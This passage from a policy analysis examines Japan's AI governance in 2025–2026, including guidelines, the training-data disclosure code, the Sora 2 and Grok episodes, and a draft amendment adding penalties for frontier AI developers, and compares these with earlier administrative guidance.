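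These reasons resemble those scholars gave for compliance with MITI, and they raise the same problem of evidence. Yoshinaga does not measure how many companies follow the guidelines or give an example of a foreign company that suffered for ignoring them. She also appeals to the ideal of harmony (*wa*), which Upham thought often concealed self-interest. She accepts that the model rests on trust and that the government may need stronger rules if trust is not enough.

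Public procurement is a more concrete source of pressure. In May 2025 Japan's Digital Agency issued a guideline for ministries that buy or use generative AI, which applies the principles of the AI Guidelines for Business to government contracts. The agency's March 2026 proposal, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定案*, would extend the guideline to more kinds of generative AI and revise the check sheets that officials use for procurement and contracts.

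*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) includes this guideline in its comparison of jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, meaning a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that builds the most capable general-purpose models. It classifies 101 laws, guidelines and strategies by what they require and whether the requirements are binding, in four areas: assessing serious risks, testing models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents.

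Japan had 25 provisions, none of them in binding law, and was one of only five jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area. The count covers only rules aimed at general-purpose AI, so the broadly worded AI Promotion Act does not add to it. The procurement guideline stood out because its provisions read like orders. A supplier has to pass checks before a system goes live and again after a major update to the model. Schwab and colleagues coded these provisions as mandatory in wording but classed the guideline as soft law because it creates no legally enforceable duty.

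To explain the mismatch, Schwab and colleagues cite a Japanese expert who said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert's example was the screening of telecommunications suppliers on security grounds, where the government issued guidance without naming its target, but everyone knew whom it meant. Schwab and colleagues conclude that a country without binding AI law may still compel companies in practice.

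That may be true, but the explanation rests on one anonymous interviewee. The study coded documents and did not observe how companies behaved, a limitation it acknowledges. Telecommunications is also a favourable case, since Japanese network operators need radio licences from MIC. And a supplier can follow a procurement guideline without any special respect for ministries, because the government is the customer and a supplier that fails the checks may lose the sale. The contract gives the government the kind of leverage that Johnson described, but only over frontier developers that want government business, directly or through a Japanese partner.

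Civil liability may give the guidelines force outside government contracts. The law firm Kitahama Partners says they are increasingly a de facto standard. If a company skips a proper risk analysis, or knows of a serious risk and still lets an agent act without human approval, an injured person could use this to argue that the company was negligent or its product defective, and a customer could argue that the company broke its contract. The firm adds that there are very few precedents, and lawyers have not settled whether a contract that an AI agent makes without permission binds the user. Liability gives a company a good reason to keep records and follow the guidelines, but it depends on someone suffering harm, tracing it to the company and suing.

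### The training-data code of 2026

In August 2026 the government adopted a code in which it asks AI companies to disclose how they train their models. The code is a useful example because companies may be reluctant to share this information. The Cabinet Office had published a draft in December 2025 and taken public comments until late January. *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026), an article on the games news site Automaton, describes the final version.

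The code applies to companies that provide generative AI, including foreign companies whose services target the Japanese market. Under the code, these companies should publish information about their training process, the types of data they use and how they collect it. If a copyright holder or user asks whether particular protected material is in the training data, and certain conditions are met, the company should answer. The aim is to help people find out whether a company may have infringed their copyright.

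Companies can comply with the code or explain why they will not. The government planned to start taking responses in autumn 2026 and to publish a list of the companies that comply, with links to their disclosures. Listing these companies is gentler and legally safer than naming those that refuse, although anyone could notice that a well-known company was missing. Like the AI Guidelines for Business, the code is soft law, not administrative guidance.

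V reports that many Japanese users welcomed the effort but doubted that companies, especially large foreign ones, would comply when the government could not punish them. The code does not require companies to disclose sensitive information about trade secrets or safety. A developer could describe its data in general terms, withhold the details as trade secrets, and perhaps still appear on the list.

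These doubts seem well founded. A detailed disclosure could help copyright holders sue, and a company that would rather nobody disclosed anything gains little when its competitors comply. The code also doesn't make any licence or contract depend on how a company responds. A large Japanese company might still comply to stay on good terms with the government and with the publishers and studios it works with. A foreign developer's main incentive is reputation, so how much detail it publishes will be more informative than whether it appears on the list.

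## Whether guidance can constrain frontier developers: the record of 2025 and 2026

MITI could threaten Sumitomo Metal in 1965 because it controlled the company's coal supply. No Japanese ministry has comparable leverage over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies raise money and train models mainly outside Japan, and they don't need a licence to offer a new model in Japan. Officials therefore have to rely on other kinds of pressure.

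### What Japan can and cannot withhold

The nearest equivalent to coal as a source of leverage is access to the Japanese market. A developer without it would lose paying users and corporate customers, but the government has no general power to exclude an AI company for ignoring advice. The government can use public contracts more easily, but they matter only to developers that want its business. OpenAI and Anthropic also have Japanese subsidiaries, which officials can contact and could fine if the law ever allowed it.

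Existing law is stronger than guidance, but only within its own field. In April 2026 the government submitted a bill to fine businesses that repeatedly commit serious breaches of the privacy law, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Fine Repeat Personal Info Rule Violators* (2026). The Diet passed the revision in July and at the same time eased limits on using personal data to develop AI, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). The prospect of a fine might make a developer more careful with personal data, but it would not help an official who wanted the same developer to test whether its model could help build a biological weapon. Officials also could not lawfully use the privacy law to pressure the developer into testing, the way MITI used coal to pressure Sumitomo.

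The guidelines under the AI Promotion Act cover overseas companies that provide or use AI in Japan. But as the law firm Clifford Chance points out in *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026), the guidelines set no mandatory standards and do not define "appropriateness". An official would find it hard to show that a foreign developer had fallen short of the guidelines.

### Sora 2, Grok and Mythos

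On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes short videos from written descriptions. Users soon made clips of characters from Japanese anime and games. On 10 October Kiuchi Minoru, then the minister for intellectual property and AI strategy, said that the Cabinet Office had asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright. The request needed no special statute, since it asked the company to respect existing Japanese copyright law. That law allows much training on protected works, but a video that closely copies a protected character can still infringe.

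OpenAI changed its policy, but the Japanese request is unlikely to be the main reason. On 3 October, a week before Kiuchi spoke, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised copyright holders more control over their characters. American film studios were also objecting, and they could sue. Japanese rights holders were still unhappy at the end of the month, when a trade association of anime, manga and game companies asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' work without permission.

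Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, is a similar case. Around the turn of the year, people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. On 16 January 2026 Onoda Kimi, who had taken over AI strategy, said that the Cabinet Office had asked X for better safeguards and would consider legal measures if nothing improved. Article 16 suits this case well, because the images had already harmed people's rights. But X had announced limits on editing pictures of real people a day or two before her statement. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British media regulator, which can impose large fines, had opened an investigation. This foreign pressure explains X's decision better than Japan's request does.

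In June 2026 the Japanese government named Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, as a cybersecurity risk in a draft revision of the national AI plan, according to a blog post by the vendor Tech Jack Solutions. The United States had put export controls on the same family of models a week earlier. Naming a product in a national plan is not a request to its maker, so the episode cannot show whether Anthropic would have complied with one. It does suggest that Japan can depend on a developer rather than the reverse, because an American company and the American government controlled a model that Japanese organisations might want for finding weaknesses in their own systems.

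None of these episodes is a good test of guidance. In the Sora and Grok cases, each company had begun to change course before the minister spoke, and others had given it stronger reasons to do so.

### The inquiries that some companies refused

The government's own review provided better evidence. On 22 October 2026 the chief cabinet secretary, Kihara, told the minister in charge of AI to review the AI Promotion Act and related laws and to strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which evaluates the safety of AI models. The Prime Minister's Office published the instruction. A Cabinet Office working group first met six days later. Its seven members included academics, lawyers, the head of an AI company and a representative of Keidanren, the main business federation. Shishido Jōji of the University of Tokyo chaired the group.

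The minutes do not record who said what. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises them in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). One view was that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some places but not others, and that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. Another was that Article 16 refers to cases in which someone's rights have already been harmed, so it is unclear whether officials can ask for a report when there is only a risk of harm. A third was that the laws on particular industries apply close to the point of use, so no rules cover the development and testing of models.

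Some members were wary of new law because they did not want an AI statute to take over problems that privacy law or industry regulation could handle, and because they feared that companies unsure whether the rules applied to them would hold back.

The working group's draft outline of 18 November went further than the minutes. According to the same site's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), the outline recorded that the state had carried out inquiries under Article 16 and that some companies had not cooperated, but it did not name the companies or the inquiries. Those companies may have been small or Japanese, so the outline does not prove that a frontier developer refused to cooperate.

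It is still the most direct official evidence on the question. A request for information usually burdens a company less than a request to change its product, although the answer may reveal trade secrets. Officials may also have faced fewer restrictions than usual, because the Administrative Procedure Act has an exception for collecting information. If some companies refused even so, then not every company in Japan hears guidance as an order.

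### The draft amendment, step by step

Cabinet Office staff presented a first draft of the new rules on 11 November, and the working group's outline followed a week later. On 27 November the government set out an outline of the bill, which had not advanced beyond that stage by the end of the month. *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press report carried by Tuoi Tre News, states that the government aims to finalise the bill early and submit it to the Diet.

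The working group divided AI by capability and type of risk. It saw a strong need for binding law only where a highly capable model poses one of a few severe risks, such as cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, or unexpected behaviour that seriously disrupts society. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with everything else. The new rules would cover a provider, including a foreign one, if its AI were capable enough to play a central part in such harm and people in Japan used it to a certain extent. The group considered exempting specialised systems with little risk, and was reluctant to put the same duties on a company that only builds another company's model into its product.

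The working group had not decided how capable a model must be. For comparison, the Cabinet Office cited laws that set thresholds by the amount of computation used in training. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training reaches 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while California and some other American states set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. A member objected that developers will need less computation over time to achieve the same ability, so the government should also measure what models can do.

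Covered providers would have a duty to take measures against these risks. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Kyodo News report, gives examples: a model should refuse to explain how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and the provider should prevent it from accidentally breaking into other companies' servers. Users would face no penalties under the new rules. According to Jiji Press, the government apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

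Providers would have to report serious incidents and answer government demands for information. The duty to answer would fill the gap that the Article 16 inquiries exposed.

If officials thought a provider's safeguards were inadequate, they would first recommend improvements. They could issue an order if the provider ignored the recommendation.

A provider would face a penalty for breaching a reporting duty or defying an order, but not for poor safeguards alone. The working group called this an indirect penalty and considered it inappropriate to punish the development or use of AI itself. One passage of its outline seems to apply penalties to ignoring a recommendation, but in the outline's list of provisions and in Kyodo's account of the later version, they apply to defying an order.

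A recommendation without a penalty is still administrative guidance, whereas an order has legal force and a company can challenge it in court. Officials could lawfully warn a developer that an order might follow if the case met the conditions for one. Unlike MITI's threat over coal, this warning would involve a power over the same matter as the request.

The size of the penalties will remain uncertain until the government publishes the bill. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for disobeying an order and up to a year in prison for individuals. He adds that officials could inspect premises, penalise false reports and name companies that disregarded recommendations or orders, and that the government would submit the bill to the ordinary Diet session of 2027. The working group's outline of 18 November contained no figures,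 and Jiji Press gave none in its report on the later version.

### What the companies wanted

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from abroad. The Cabinet Office published submissions from four of them but withheld those of Sakana AI and OpenAI.

Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were not enough. It supported clear rules and government oversight, but only for developers of the most advanced models. It said their binding duties could include reporting serious incidents and publishing or filing a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one another's model evaluations and reports, and proposed that a company's report under the Hiroshima AI Process count towards its legal duties in Japan.

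Google advised against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose requirements that companies must meet before releasing a model. If Japan did require incident reports, Google wanted them to fit the existing system for reporting cyber incidents and to cover cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. It also argued that safety standards should apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its home country or whether it publishes its model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run the model).

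SB Intuitions, part of the SoftBank group, was most concerned about foreign competitors. It warned that if the rules did not reach services run from abroad, the burden would fall on companies in Japan that took precautions. It also wanted officials to ask only for the information they needed and to protect trade secrets.

Each company's position serves its own interests. Anthropic must already meet rules in California and the EU, so a Japanese duty that accepted the same paperwork would add little cost and would also bind its rivals. SB Intuitions would gain from rules that applied equally to larger foreign competitors. This self-interest is no reason to dismiss their arguments. A company's support for a rule that binds its rivals may make the rule easier to enforce, as the cement makers' support did for their cartel.

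The working group accepted much of what the companies asked for, promising to align the rules with those of other countries, protect trade secrets, avoid duplicate reports and cover foreign services. It did not give Google everything, because it wanted the government to be able to gather information when serious harm was likely, as well as after it had happened. The process resembled the one Haley described, in that officials settled the content of a rule with the companies that would have to follow it, but this time the officials also asked for a power to compel.

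### A failure of guidance, or a sanction behind it

The amendment can be read as the government's admission that guidance failed. *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (Jiji Press, 2024) reported that the government's advisers wanted the AI Promotion Act partly to help officials get information from companies, but some companies still refused to help. Under the advisers' test for when to legislate, that refusal is a reason for binding law.

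The other reading is that Japan is adding a sanction to a system it intends to keep. According to the official summary of the 2025 interim report, the advisers already planned to keep studying the system after the first measures, to deal with future risks. At the working group's first meeting, Shiozaki Akihisa, the state minister at the Cabinet Office, rejected a simple choice between tighter and looser regulation. In May, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) had taken a similar line in a section on moving from the strength of regulation to the design of trust. Officials are still revising the AI Guidelines for Business. A separate group met three times between August and October 2026 to reconsider the guidelines' treatment of risk, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026).

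The second reading describes the scope of the amendment better. Most companies would remain under soft law, and even a frontier developer would normally receive a recommendation before an order. But the first reading is hard to reject when it comes to the supply of information, because some companies refused the government's requests and it now wants to punish such refusals.

There is less evidence on safety measures. The working group justified the new duty by pointing to the growing danger of AI-assisted attacks and the laws in California and the EU. It did not cite a developer that had ignored advice to make a model safer. Guidance on safety may have failed, or officials may have decided that the possible harm was too great to wait and find out whether it had.

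### Enforcement abroad

The amendment would formally cover foreign developers, but the working group's members doubted that Japan could enforce it against them. IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), a summary of another Kyodo report, describes the aim as dealing with malicious companies that refuse to talk. Such companies are also the least likely to pay a fine voluntarily.

Enforcement would depend largely on whether the company has people or assets in Japan. Officials could deliver an order to a local subsidiary and, if the law made the subsidiary responsible, collect a fine from it. A company with no Japanese office could ignore both unless a foreign government helped. Imprisoning managers who are in the United States would be even harder. The extradition treaty between the two countries requires that the offence be punishable by more than a year in prison in both, so the reported maximum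 of one year would be too short.

A fine of 100 million yen would also be small for a frontier developer. The Cabinet Office's comparison lists civil penalties of up to $1 million under the American state laws, and fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros in the EU. Japanese prosecutors would have to bring the case, and Haley found that they rarely prosecuted companies.

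The penalties could still matter to a company that wants to stay in Japan. A public finding that it had broken the law might alarm banks, government buyers and other customers who would overlook its refusal of a request. Similar indirect pressure stopped Satō's petrol imports, but this pressure would rest on a published order that the company could contest. The working group's list of powers did not mention suspending or blocking a service. Such a power would let the government use market access as leverage, though using it would also hurt the Japanese businesses that depend on the service.

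Open-weight models are the hardest to control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can copy them and run the model on their own computers, and regulators cannot recall the copies by issuing an order to the developer. The working group noted that officials may not know who made such a model. Faisal lists the Chinese developer DeepSeek among the companies the amendment would cover, but a fine on DeepSeek would not stop anyone in Japan from using a model they had already downloaded.
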